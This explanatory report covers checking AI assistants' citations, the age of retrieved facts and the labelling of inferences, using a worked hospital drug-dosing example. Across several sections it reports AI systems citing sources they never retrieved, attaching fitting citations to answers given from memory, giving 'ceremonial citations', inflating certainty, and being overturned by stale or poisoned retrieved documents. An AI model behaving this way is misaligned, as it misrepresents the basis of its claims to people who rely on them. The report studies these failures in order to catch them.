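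Incomplete databases can lead AI tools to report correct citations as false. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI agents that look for bad citations in extracts from legal briefs. The extracts included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of US court rulings, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 reported 25.0% as false and confirmed others through further searches. A checker should therefore be able to report "could not determine", and a person should then look in a more complete database.

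An agent may also cite a real source that it never retrieved. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes an agent's literature review in which 7 of the 21 cited identifiers had never appeared in its search results. The agent's developers now compare every identifier with the material it retrieved. The hospital could do the same with its log, which would be a stricter check than opening the link.

After Jeong corrected the lookup, only 0.7% of the biomedical citations turned out not to exist. The results for legal drafting are less reassuring. Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT models write legal documents from the same 92 prompts. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or attached to the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models are not necessarily more reliable in this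 respect, and they also put more citations in each document.

### Does the passage support the claim?

In most citation failures today, the source is real but doesn't support the claim. One of Jeong's agents wrote that the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%, and cited a paper on eye disease that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the agent had named the correct trial, but a reader who followed the link could not have confirmed either one.

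Jeong used an AI judge to compare each real citation with the title and abstract of the cited paper. The judge classified 15.9% as not supporting the claim, while a judge from another company classified 10.6% that way. Reading the full text for a sample of 149 gave a similar rate, 16.1%. A small check by people without medical expertise flagged fewer, and medical experts have not yet reviewed the results, so the true rate is uncertain, but it is still at least ten times the rate of invented sources. AI-written reference answers used for testing can have the same problem. About 74% of the citations in Jeong's reference answers did not support the claim, though nearly all of the cited sources existed.

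General research agents often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of claims that the cited page supported ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

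These figures may be somewhat harsh, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the model may not have meant it to cover them. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, however, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links remained as good as before. The way the software assigned citations would not easily explain that drop. A long list of sources is therefore poor evidence of careful research.

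The largest audit with human graders is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers about news from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%, such as a claim that wasn't on the cited page or a lack of any sources. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

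The answers date from May and June 2025. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's content where possible, which may have prompted Gemini to claim sources it did not have. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since its earlier study.

Lawyers' research tools retrieve cases from a legal database, which should make invented cases rare. *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, therefore also counts an answer as a hallucination if it falsely claims that a source supports a statement. In 2024 the researchers put more than 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which had advertised that their tools avoided hallucinations, and checked the answers by hand. The 17% to 33% error rates that UNC Law Library cites come from this study. Both companies have since released newer products, so these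 rates are out of date, but a supplier's promise of "hallucination-free citations" may still mean only that the cited cases exist.

The next table separates the two kinds of failure. It includes *BizSage* (2026), which checked 20 literature surveys from each of several research agents.

| Audit | What it graded | Source does not exist | Source exists but fails the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong | 4,863 citations by biomedical agents | 0.7% | 15.9%, or 10.6% with a second judge |
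| Liu and colleagues | Legal documents written by GPT-5.1 | 6.57%, including wrong case names | Not measured |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports by 11 commercial models | 0% to 6% of links did not open | 23% to 61% of claims |
| *BizSage* | Surveys by one agent, InternAgent-1.5 | Five citations | About 40% of the real ones came from unrelated fields |
| EBU | 2,709 news answers | Not counted separately | 31% of answers had a significant sourcing problem of either kind |

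The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. But in the rows that report both problems, the second is much larger, and a program that only opens links will miss nearly all of it.

Software can help compare claims with passages. Liu and colleagues planted five kinds of error in real legal briefs and added some wrong summaries that AI models had written. The agent that was best at finding errors, running on GPT-5, found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 was correct in 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors. About half of the extracts contained an error, so a larger share of flags would be false in cleaner documents. These programs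 are useful for deciding where a lawyer should look first. They also found more than ten citation errors that human authors had made before such tools existed.

### Is the source fit for this use?

A passage can contain exactly what an AI tool's answer claims and still be an unsuitable source. In an EBU study, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini based part of its answer on a satirical radio segment and presented it as news. Another answer in the study, given to an American broadcaster about Chinese exports, cited an eBay listing.

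Whether a source is suitable depends as much on the decision as on the source itself. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real ruling supports a legal claim only if it has authority in the relevant place and court at the relevant time. One tool that Magesh and colleagues tested gave the "undue burden" test as the current US constitutional standard for abortion laws. It cited a real case, but the Supreme Court had overruled that standard in 2022. Similarly, a drug manufacturer's product information is a good source for the drug's dose limit but a poor one for whether a rival drug is safer.

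A hospital can have its software accept only sources on an approved list, which would have excluded the eBay listing, but it can't list every use of every source. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 questions on US law without knowing who had written them, and scored the quality of the cited sources separately from accuracy. Specialist legal products and ChatGPT were equally accurate, at 80%, but the specialist products scored six points higher on their sources. All the AI products also outscored lawyers who worked without AI, though suppliers could withdraw before publication, so the published results may favour the products. The reason for having a professional judge whether a source is suitable is therefore that he or she knows what the answer will be used for.

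### Are two sources independent?

Agreement between sources is evidence only if the sources could have disagreed. For example, a score of 34 in a discharge summary comes from the same blood sample as the laboratory record, so if the laboratory mixed up the tubes, both are wrong.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) sets out a good test, which is to trace each source to its "evidence root", the place its support for the claim ultimately comes from. Two newspapers that reprint the same press release share a root, as do two queries to the same database. An article reporting what "multiple outlets" have found adds no root of its own.

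Wording is an unreliable guide to whether reports share a source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that translations and summaries of one source can look unrelated, while independent investigations can produce nearly identical reports. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a program that checked whether a news report added new names or quotations recognised most copies that an AI model had reworded, but only 17% of ordinary articles that derived from the same source. Interpreting the remaining clues, such as news agency credits, publication times and shared mistakes, often requires somebody who knows how the field produces its information. Identifying the copies shows only how many independent sources there are, and even ten independent reports can contain the same error.

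### Grading an answer claim by claim

Suppose the chief pharmacist is reviewing the rule that halves the dose below a score of 30. The assistant, which can also search the web, writes a briefing with 12 claims and 8 citations. A senior pharmacist opens every source and grades each claim. A claim counts as supported only if a suitable source states all of it. A citation passes only if it supports every claim the briefing cites it for.

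| Claim | Citation | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The kidneys remove most of the drug | A, product information | Yes | |
| 2. The manufacturer advises half the dose below 30 | A | Yes | |
| 3. Too much of the drug can cause bleeding | A | Yes | |
| 4. The hospital's rule uses the same limit | B, hospital dose rule | Yes | |
| 5. Half the dose works as well in patients below 30 | C, trial report | No | The trial excluded patients below 30 |
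| 6. Patients below 30 bled more often on the full dose | D, study of patient records | Yes | |
| 7. That study followed patients for a year | D | Yes | |
| 8. A second study found the same | E, medical news article | No | The article reports study D |
| 9. A national guideline sets the limit at 30 | F, guideline | No | The guideline does not exist |
| 10. Some hospitals use a limit of 40 | G, anonymous forum post | No | The post says so, but nobody can tell who wrote it |
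| 11. Last year 20 patients below 30 received the drug | H, query to the records tool | Yes | The output begins "Found 20 patients" |
| 12. None of them bled | None | No | The assistant ran no query about bleeding |

Seven of the 12 claims (58%) are supported. Four of the eight citations (50%) hold up, namely A, B, D and H. A program that checked only whether the sources exist would have passed seven of the eight citations (88%).

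The hospital needs both figures because the assistant could easily improve one without improving the other. If it deleted its four bad citations, all the remaining ones would be good, but the briefing would still have only seven supported claims. The assistant could also raise the first figure by adding more easy claims from the product information.

Claim 11 could contain an error that neither figure would show. If the records tool returns at most 20 patients and the true number is 61, the claim is wrong even though the pharmacist graded it correctly against the output and a signed receipt would match. Somebody would find the mistake only by reading the tool's code or running the query without the limit.

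Software could have done several of these checks, such as finding that guideline F does not exist and that claim 12 has no query behind it. It might also have matched article E to study D. Noticing that a trial excluded the patients in question takes someone who knows to look for that. Claim 5 is the most important in the briefing because it is the only evidence that patients on half the dose still get proper treatment, so the senior pharmacist should have graded it first. If claim 5 failed, the briefing would be a bad basis for the dose rule even if the other 11 claims were supported.

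## Testing whether retrieved information is still current

The kidney score of 34 passed every check on its source but was out of date when the pharmacist relied on it. Information is current if it is recent enough for the decision at hand. To test this, someone first has to find out what the date beside the information refers to.

### Four dates for one score

A retrieved fact can have four dates, and a tool may return only one of them without a label.

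| Date | In the hospital | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| When the fact held | Nine days ago, when a nurse took the blood | The record may leave it out |
| When somebody published it | Eight days ago, when the laboratory released the result | A small correction can make an old result look new |
| When a system indexed or cached it | Last night, when the records tool refreshed its stored copy | Copying a score does not make the blood any fresher |
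| When the assistant fetched it | This morning | The assistant may have reached only a stored copy |

The date that matters for the dose is when the blood sample was taken, not when the record was last updated. If the tool returned "34, updated last night", even a careful pharmacist might mistake the result for a recent one and approve the full dose.

Health record systems already have separate fields for these dates. In the test result format published by the standards organisation HL7, an "effective" field holds the clinically relevant time and an "issued" field holds the time the result became available. For laboratory tests, the effective date is the day the specimen was collected, according to Allscripts' guide for programmers, *Measurements and simple assertions*. The time of the record's last update can differ from both, according to the documentation of Medplum, a supplier of health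 record software. If a clerk corrects a typing error this morning, the update time changes, but the score is still nine days old.

The effective and issued dates are both optional in HL7's format, so a record with a score but no sample date is still valid. The builder of the records tool has to add a check for the date.

### How each date misleads

Some decisions need an earlier version of a fact rather than the latest one. A hospital reviewing an old overdose, for example, needs the dose rule that applied that day. Tax rules raise the same problem, because articles of the French tax code keep their numbers when parliament changes their content. Article 219 set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018 and has set it at 25% since 2022. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested eleven models on 209 questions about past tax rules. The models averaged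 2.7% with an index of current texts only and 98.3% with an index of dated versions. The low score was almost inevitable, because the researchers chose questions whose answers no longer appear in the current text. The high score is more informative, since it shows that software can find the right version once it has dates to search by.

Publication dates are easy to change. Google (2019) told news sites not to "artificially freshen a story without adding significant information". *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a new date alone affects how models rank search results. Seven models, now old, ranked 100 passages for each query. The researchers then gave the passages invented dates, from 1926 for the best match to 2025 for the worst, and had the models rank them again. Every model moved passages with newer dates up, in one case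 by 95 places. Larger models did so less. The dates of real search results rarely differ by a century, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

A source's date may also be a guess. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) measured the age of web sources with software that searched each page's hidden data and visible text for dates. The software gave publication dates priority over modification dates and marked a page as undated if it found neither.

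Even a correct publication date can mislead, because nobody has to remove a page when its advice expires, and an old guideline can stay online with no sign of the change. Doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely to heart attack patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, list this among the standard recommendations that experts later withdrew or narrowed.

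Caching adds a delay that readers can't see. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI services about web pages they controlled, changed the pages and asked again. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. They also asked for public figures that change every few seconds or minutes. Google's answers were almost always current, but OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. These delays hardly matter for a dose rule that changes once a year, but they could matter a great deal for a drug recall.

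Websites can specify how long others may reuse a copy of a page, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI largely ignored this setting. In October 2026, Anthropic began to respect the strictest form of the setting on the researchers' own pages. Because search services can change in this way, a hospital's test of one can also become outdated.

An AI tool can give outdated information even after fetching the current version of a page. After OpenAI's service had fetched the new version of a page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still gave the old content. Of the services Chen and colleagues studied, only Anthropic's programming interface reported when it had retrieved a page, and none showed the retrieval time to the person reading the answer.

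### The test

A hospital can test any retrieved fact in four steps:

1. State how fast the fact can change, counting only changes that would alter the decision.
2. Set a maximum age before looking anything up.
3. Compare that limit with the time since the fact held.
4. If the fact is too old, or has no date, get a newer one or decline to answer.

The limit on a result's age has to be set before the search because people who already have a result are tempted to relax the limit to keep it. A pharmacist with a queue of prescriptions and a nine-day-old score of 34 on the screen has a reason to decide that the score is recent enough.

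Searching again may not return a newer fact. The assistant will keep getting the same score from the laboratory record until the patient has another blood test. For a web page, the software may need to request a fresh copy. Anthropic's interface lets programmers do this, but Chen and colleagues found no such option for OpenAI or xAI.

Time limits in existing software often measure something other than the age of the information. *ToolCaching* (2026) proposes a way to avoid repeating tool calls. Its method lets software reuse real-time data for 60 seconds, computed results for 300 seconds and static knowledge for an hour, counted from when the software stores the result. A nine-day-old score that arrived a minute ago would pass, so the hospital needs a separate limit on the age of the blood sample.

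Missing dates are another weak point. *TimelyRAG* (2026) describes a search system that dates a text by the period it refers to or, if that is missing, by when the text entered the collection. This is sensible for ranking documents, because a useful one might otherwise disappear from the results. In a dosing decision, however, the same rule would treat a score with no sample date as last night's score if it was entered last night.

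### Calculating a maximum age

Suppose that changes large enough to alter the decision happen at random, at an average rate of r per day. Divide the time t since the blood sample into n short intervals. The chance of a change in any one interval is about rt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The chance of at least one change is therefore:

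1 − exp(−rt)

If the hospital tolerates a risk of p, it can set this expression equal to p and solve for t. With ln as the natural logarithm, the maximum age is:

−ln(1 − p) / r

If, for illustration, a patient like this one has one material change every 30 days, r is 1/30. For a nine-day-old score, rt is 0.3, so the chance that the score is out of date is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%. If the hospital tolerates a 5% chance of this, the maximum age is 0.0513 × 30, or about 1.5 days, and the pharmacist's score is nearly six times too old. When p is small, p/r gives almost the same maximum age.

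The result depends heavily on the rate, as these invented examples show.

| Patient | One material change every | Chance that a nine-day-old score is out of date | Maximum age at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, living at home | 365 days | 2.4% | 19 days |
| In hospital, as in the case above | 30 days | 26% | 1.5 days |
| Kidneys already getting worse | 2 days | 99% | 2.5 hours |

A hospital could estimate the rate from its own records. If patients with scores just above 30 spent a total of 1,200 days in hospital, and their scores fell below 30 on 40 occasions, the rate is one fall per 30 patient-days. The hospital should count patients with much higher scores separately. A patient with a score of 80 is far less likely to fall below 30 within nine days, so an older test may be good enough.

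The tolerance depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an overdose is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test and the delay it causes, a new test is worthwhile once the chance of needing it exceeds one in 20, or 5%. For a drug that can cause serious bleeding, 5% seems too high. A 1% limit would make the maximum age about seven hours.

### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes that changes occur at random and at a constant rate. Neither assumption holds for a patient who is already getting worse. If the pharmacist knows that the patient has been vomiting for two days, which can harm the kidneys, the average for other patients is irrelevant, and the pharmacist should order a new test regardless of the formula's result.

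Some facts change on a schedule. French finance laws amend the tax code every year, so a rate that someone looks up just before the new law takes effect may soon be wrong, while one looked up just after may stay correct for months. For facts like these, the date of the next scheduled change is a better cutoff than a maximum age.

An average rate can also hide large differences between queries. *TwinHash* (2026), which studies when AI agents can safely reuse earlier tool results, found that 28.6% of web queries returned different results over 65 days. Using the formula, this means one change in about 193 days and a maximum age of about ten days at 5% risk. But results may never change for some queries and may change every hour for others, for which ten days would be far too long. Different search results also don't always mean a different answer.

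The hospital's estimate could be biased. Doctors mostly repeat tests for patients they are worried about, so a rate based on repeat tests will be too high for everyone else. The formula also counts a score that fell and then recovered as out of date. Both errors lead to extra blood tests, which is safer than doing too few.

No estimate is needed when a source signals its changes. In *TwinHash*, agents reused no outdated results when the software signalled every change before the next read. The laboratory could send such a signal when a new score arrives, but not when a patient's kidneys get worse between tests.

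### What AI systems do with outdated sources

Models often accept outdated documents. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official advice had changed. On questions the models had answered correctly by themselves, reading an outdated document led a Llama model to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37% of the time, without any instruction to trust the document. Instructing the models to follow the document raised the rates to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. Distrusting all retrieved material would not solve the problem, because models need it most for fast-changing facts. Yang and colleagues found that models also adopted false search results most often for these facts.

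Adding a date to a document does little to help a model judge whether the advice is still current. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 old documents and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the advice was sometimes valid and sometimes out of date. The models barely changed their answers. When the text also stated when the advice stopped applying, a large Qwen model switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases and a large Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. These are older open models, and newer ones may be better at working out what a date implies. Still, it takes little effort to write "expired on 1 March" beside a guideline as well as the year of publication.

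The choice of collection also matters. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested two models on 115 questions about laws that had changed after the models' training. With a curated collection of laws, they scored between 0.78 and 0.88 on four measures, including whether they applied the right version, compared with 0.25 to 0.67 with web search. In *TEMPO* (2026), a benchmark of questions that involve time, a Llama model scored 77.3 out of 100 from memory and less with every search method, although it reached 80.5 when given the right documents. A possible explanation, according to *TEMPO*, is that documents covering only part of the relevant period misled the model.

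A hospital might ask a second AI model to check whether the guidelines in an answer are still in force, and give it a register of replacements. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this kind of check on internet standards, whose publisher records which document replaced which. With a correct register, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the register. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each model caught when it had the dates, titles and summaries of both the old and new documents, with and without the faulty register.

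| Model | Without the register | With the faulty register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Changing the entry from "in force" to "no replacement recorded" did not help, although the new wording was true. When warned that the register was incomplete, all the models except Gemma again caught most of the outdated documents they had missed, but the models also went back to flagging valid ones. The results without the register may overstate how well the models detect outdated documents, since they seemed to treat a similar title or summary as evidence that one document had replaced another. For a hospital, it seems best to have ordinary software search the register and the AI model compare the documents without seeing the register's entry.

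Models are also poor at deciding when to look something up again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025), people read conversations with different time gaps before the last question and judged whether the assistant should call its tool again or answer from what it already had. Even when every message had a timestamp, no model scored above 65% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. If the hospital has set a maximum age for the information, the decision doesn't need a model.

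### Who should keep track of the dates

Only the builder of the records tool can pass on every date the tool receives, so the builder should make it return each date with its own label. A missing sample date should produce an error, to avoid the kind of silent failure that Sethi and colleagues studied.

The hospital should set the limits. The chief pharmacist already decides how old a score may be, and should write down the rate and tolerance behind each limit so that doctors can challenge them. The hospital's software should then calculate the age and apply the limit, since models are unreliable at both. Because the hospital can't control how old a search company's copies are, it should keep its own dated copies of outside guidelines and name someone to watch for replacements.

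The assistant's duty is to show the age with every score, next to the limit:

> The latest score is 34, from blood taken nine days ago. The hospital's limit for this drug is 1.5 days.

Showing the score's age is better than showing only its date because the pharmacist doesn't have to subtract. It is also better than a label such as "current", which would hide how close the score is to the limit.

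The pharmacist still has to decide whether the limit suits this patient.

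## Separating retrieved facts from inference

Choosing a dose from a kidney score requires an inference, even when the score is recent, and whoever makes that inference is responsible for it. The laboratory is responsible for the score of 34, which can be traced to its records, but not for the conclusion that "the full dose is fine", which appears in no record. The hospital is responsible for its AI assistant's conclusion, and the pharmacist is responsible for acting on it.

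How much blame the pharmacist and the hospital each deserve depends partly on whether the assistant's answer made clear that this was a conclusion for the pharmacist to judge. If it looked like an entry in the record, the pharmacist had less reason to question it, and the hospital bears more of the responsibility.

### Five labels

A hospital can give each claim in an answer one of five labels.

| Label | When it applies | How to check the claim |
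|---|---|---|
| Stated by the source | The source contains the claim, with any qualification that affects its meaning | Open the source |
| Calculated from it | A fixed rule, such as subtraction, gives the claim from stated values | Redo the calculation |
| Inferred | The claim goes beyond the sources and could be false even if they are all correct | Ask what else would have to be true |
| Assumed | The reasoning needs the claim, but no source supports it | Look for evidence, such as a new test |
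| Not found | A search ran properly and returned nothing | Find out what the search covered |

A properly done calculation must be correct if all its sources are correct, but an inference from correct sources may still be wrong. Inferences rest partly on assumptions. The hospital case contains all five.

| Claim | Label | Basis | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score was 34 on a test nine days ago | Stated | Laboratory record | Laboratory |
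| That was 4 above the limit | Calculated | 34 − 30 | Hospital, whose software does the subtraction |
| There is no newer score | Not found | Search of a stored copy, refreshed last night | Hospital records team |
| Kidney function is still above 30 | Assumed | Nothing in the record | Hospital if the answer hid the assumption, pharmacist if the answer showed it |
| The full dose is safe | Inferred | The score, the dose rule and the assumption | Hospital for the answer, pharmacist for the approval |

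The assistant's answer contained only the last row, so the pharmacist never saw the assumption that made it wrong.

### How intelligence analysts draw the line

US intelligence agencies have had a similar rule since 2007. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required agencies to evaluate whether their analysts expressed uncertainty properly, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned this requirement into a set of standards.

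*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, says analysts should clearly distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it bridges an important gap in the information. They should also explain what follows if the assumption is wrong and identify signs that would change their judgment.

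"Kidney function is still above 30" meets both tests, because the conclusion depends on it and it bridges a nine-day gap. Under this rule, the assistant would have to add that if the score has fallen below 30, the full dose is twice the patient's limit. It could also name a warning sign, such as vomiting.

The directive also fixes the meaning of words for probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
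| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is different from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The hospital's formula gave a 26% chance that a nine-day-old score had fallen below the limit, which is "unlikely" on this scale. Confidence in that estimate would be low if the hospital based it on only a few patients.

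A hospital should not get these numbers from the model. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models' reported confidence averaged 94%, whether their explanations were good or bad. People can at least challenge an estimate based on the hospital's own records.

### How medicine separates evidence from advice

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a method for writing medical guidelines. Its users rate how certain the evidence is and separately decide how strongly to recommend a treatment. *Core GRADE 1* describes these two steps in that order.

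Randomised trials start with a rating of high certainty, which reviewers can lower for problems such as a risk of bias (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 4*). *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) covers indirect evidence, such as a trial of patients unlike those the guideline is for. The trial in the chief pharmacist's briefing excluded patients with scores below 30, so it could offer only indirect evidence about them.

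The strength of a recommendation depends on benefits, harms and burdens as well as the certainty of the evidence. According to *Core GRADE 7* (2025), a recommendation is strong when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and conditional when the balance is less clear.

An assistant should keep its estimate of the patient's current score separate from its advice. The score was measured nine days ago and has probably not fallen below 30 since, but the 26% risk that it has is far above the 5% tolerance, so the assistant should still strongly advise a new test. If it ran the estimate and the advice together, it might write, "The score is probably still above 30, so the full dose is fine," which draws a dangerous conclusion from a reasonable estimate.

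### What a hospital can borrow

Experts at a 2020 conference on Directive 203 agreed that its underlying concepts apply in the private sector as well as in government (*Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference*, 2020). A hospital can adopt the rule on assumptions almost unchanged. It can also follow GRADE in recording the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the advice, with reasons. GRADE's summary tables give the certainty of the evidence for each outcome and the reasons for raising or lowering it, according to points from the *BMJ* reposted by HIFA (2025), a health information forum.

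These methods are harder for a pharmacist to use, because a guideline panel can spend months on one recommendation and a pharmacist has a minute or two. The chief pharmacist should therefore apply them once for each drug, when setting the dose rule, and the assistant should repeat the result.

Directive 203 also requires each agency to regularly review its analysts' work against the standards. Without a similar review, nobody at the hospital would know whether the labels were right.

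### Summaries that drop a qualification

A radiologist wrote that extra space behind a patient's breastbone might be due to chronic lung disease or other causes. A small Qwen model paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the disease. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *From 'May' to 'Is'* to introduce what they call certainty distortion.

In one study, five models paraphrased or simplified scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. Another model then compared each rewrite with the original, without knowing which was which. Averaged over the tasks, the rewrites changed the expressed certainty in 30% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Radiology paraphrases changed the certainty less often, in 24% to 38% of cases, but the problem grew with repetition. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the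 certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five in a row. This matters when one AI system passes its summary to another, which may rewrite it again.

Larger models also changed the certainty of the claims they paraphrased. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 27% of radiology paraphrases, about the same rate as Haiku. Instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty reduced the rate for scientific paraphrases only from 50.6% to 40.1%.

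Models also overstate the scope of findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

A claim should keep the label "stated" only if its qualifications remain intact. If the model changes "might be due to" to "is due to", the claim becomes an inference, and the radiologist is not responsible for it. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes useful questions for a reviewer, such as whether a summary omits words like "may" or presents a hypothesis as an established fact. For a short record, it is easier to have the software copy the original sentence into the answer.

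### Figures combined from two sources

Suppose the chief pharmacist asks how often patients with scores below 30 bleed on this drug. The records tool lists 20 such patients, the hospital's incident log contains two bleeds, and the assistant reports a rate of 10%. The division is correct, but the tool returns at most 20 patients and there are actually 61, so the rate is 3.3% if the log is complete.

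The figure looks like a calculation, but it depends on the assumption that both sources cover the same patients over the same period and that neither leaves anyone out. It should be labelled "inferred", with the assumption stated beside it. "Calculated" would be right if one complete list had recorded whether each patient bled. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats facts combined from several documents as inference.

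### Silence read as a negative

If a patient's record lists no allergy to a drug, the patient may have none, or nobody may have asked. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) treats missing information as evidence of absence only if the evidence completely covers what the question asks about. A complete index of a conference's papers is enough to conclude that no paper there has a certain title. The top 20 search results are not enough, and neither is a complete index of only the main track.

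Min and colleagues gave three smaller models pairs of cases that had the same question and facts and differed only in whether the evidence was complete. With a plain prompt, the models wrongly answered "no" from incomplete evidence in 37% (Qwen3.5-9B), 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 76% (Gemma 4 12B) of cases. Telling Qwen the rule and asking it to answer "unknown" when in doubt cut its rate of wrong "no" answers to 13%, but it also answered "unknown" in 31% of the cases where "no" was justified, up from 22%.

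Results were more encouraging on real drug labels. The models saw one subsection of a label's warnings and were asked about the whole warnings section. With a plain prompt, Haiku recognised only 41% of the time that it couldn't tell. When the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, all three models got all of these cases right, along with at least 95% of the cases where they saw the whole section. The same prompt worked badly on incomplete lists of conference papers, where Haiku was right in 28% of cases and Gemma in 3%. A numbered subsection is visibly part of something larger, but a shortened list looks complete, which also misled Kaynar and colleagues' agents.

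*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that software record whether a lookup found a value, found nothing, failed or returned something stale. The software should report "not found" only when the lookup worked and found nothing. The deployer should decide in advance, for each source, whether it is complete enough for "not found" to also mean "there is none". The hospital's stored copy of results dates from last night, so the assistant can report only "no newer score up to last night".

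Users can also fill the gap with their own claims. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested agents on tasks where a necessary record was missing. In one version, the requester said that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. This assurance affected the agents' actions more than the missing record alone did. If the pharmacist types "the kidneys are fine", the assistant should report that as the pharmacist's statement and continue to treat the patient's kidney function as unknown.

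### Whether models can label their own claims

Wei and colleagues had 14 models answer questions from documents and tag every factual sentence with its source sentence and whether it was a quotation, a compression (a faithful summary) or an inference. An AI judge scored the tags from 0 to 5, and its scores closely tracked human ratings.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
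| GPT-5 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GenProve, a small model trained for this task | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |

GPT-5 and Gemini scored above 4 out of 5 for the text of their answers but were not good at labelling. The labelling score was strict, because a model got zero for inference whenever the reference answer contained one and the model's tags did not, even if it had tagged the sentence as a compression. But calling an inference a compression would still mislead a pharmacist. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

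The label "stated" can be false even when the source agrees with the claim, because the model may have answered from memory and added a citation that fits. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this by changing a fact in the retrieved passages, such as a date, and asking the question again. A model that repeated the original fact had not used the passages. Six small open models did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims. The four larger ones attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims they had taken from the passages. A program that checked whether the passages supported each claim could not distinguish claims answered from memory from those taken from the passages.

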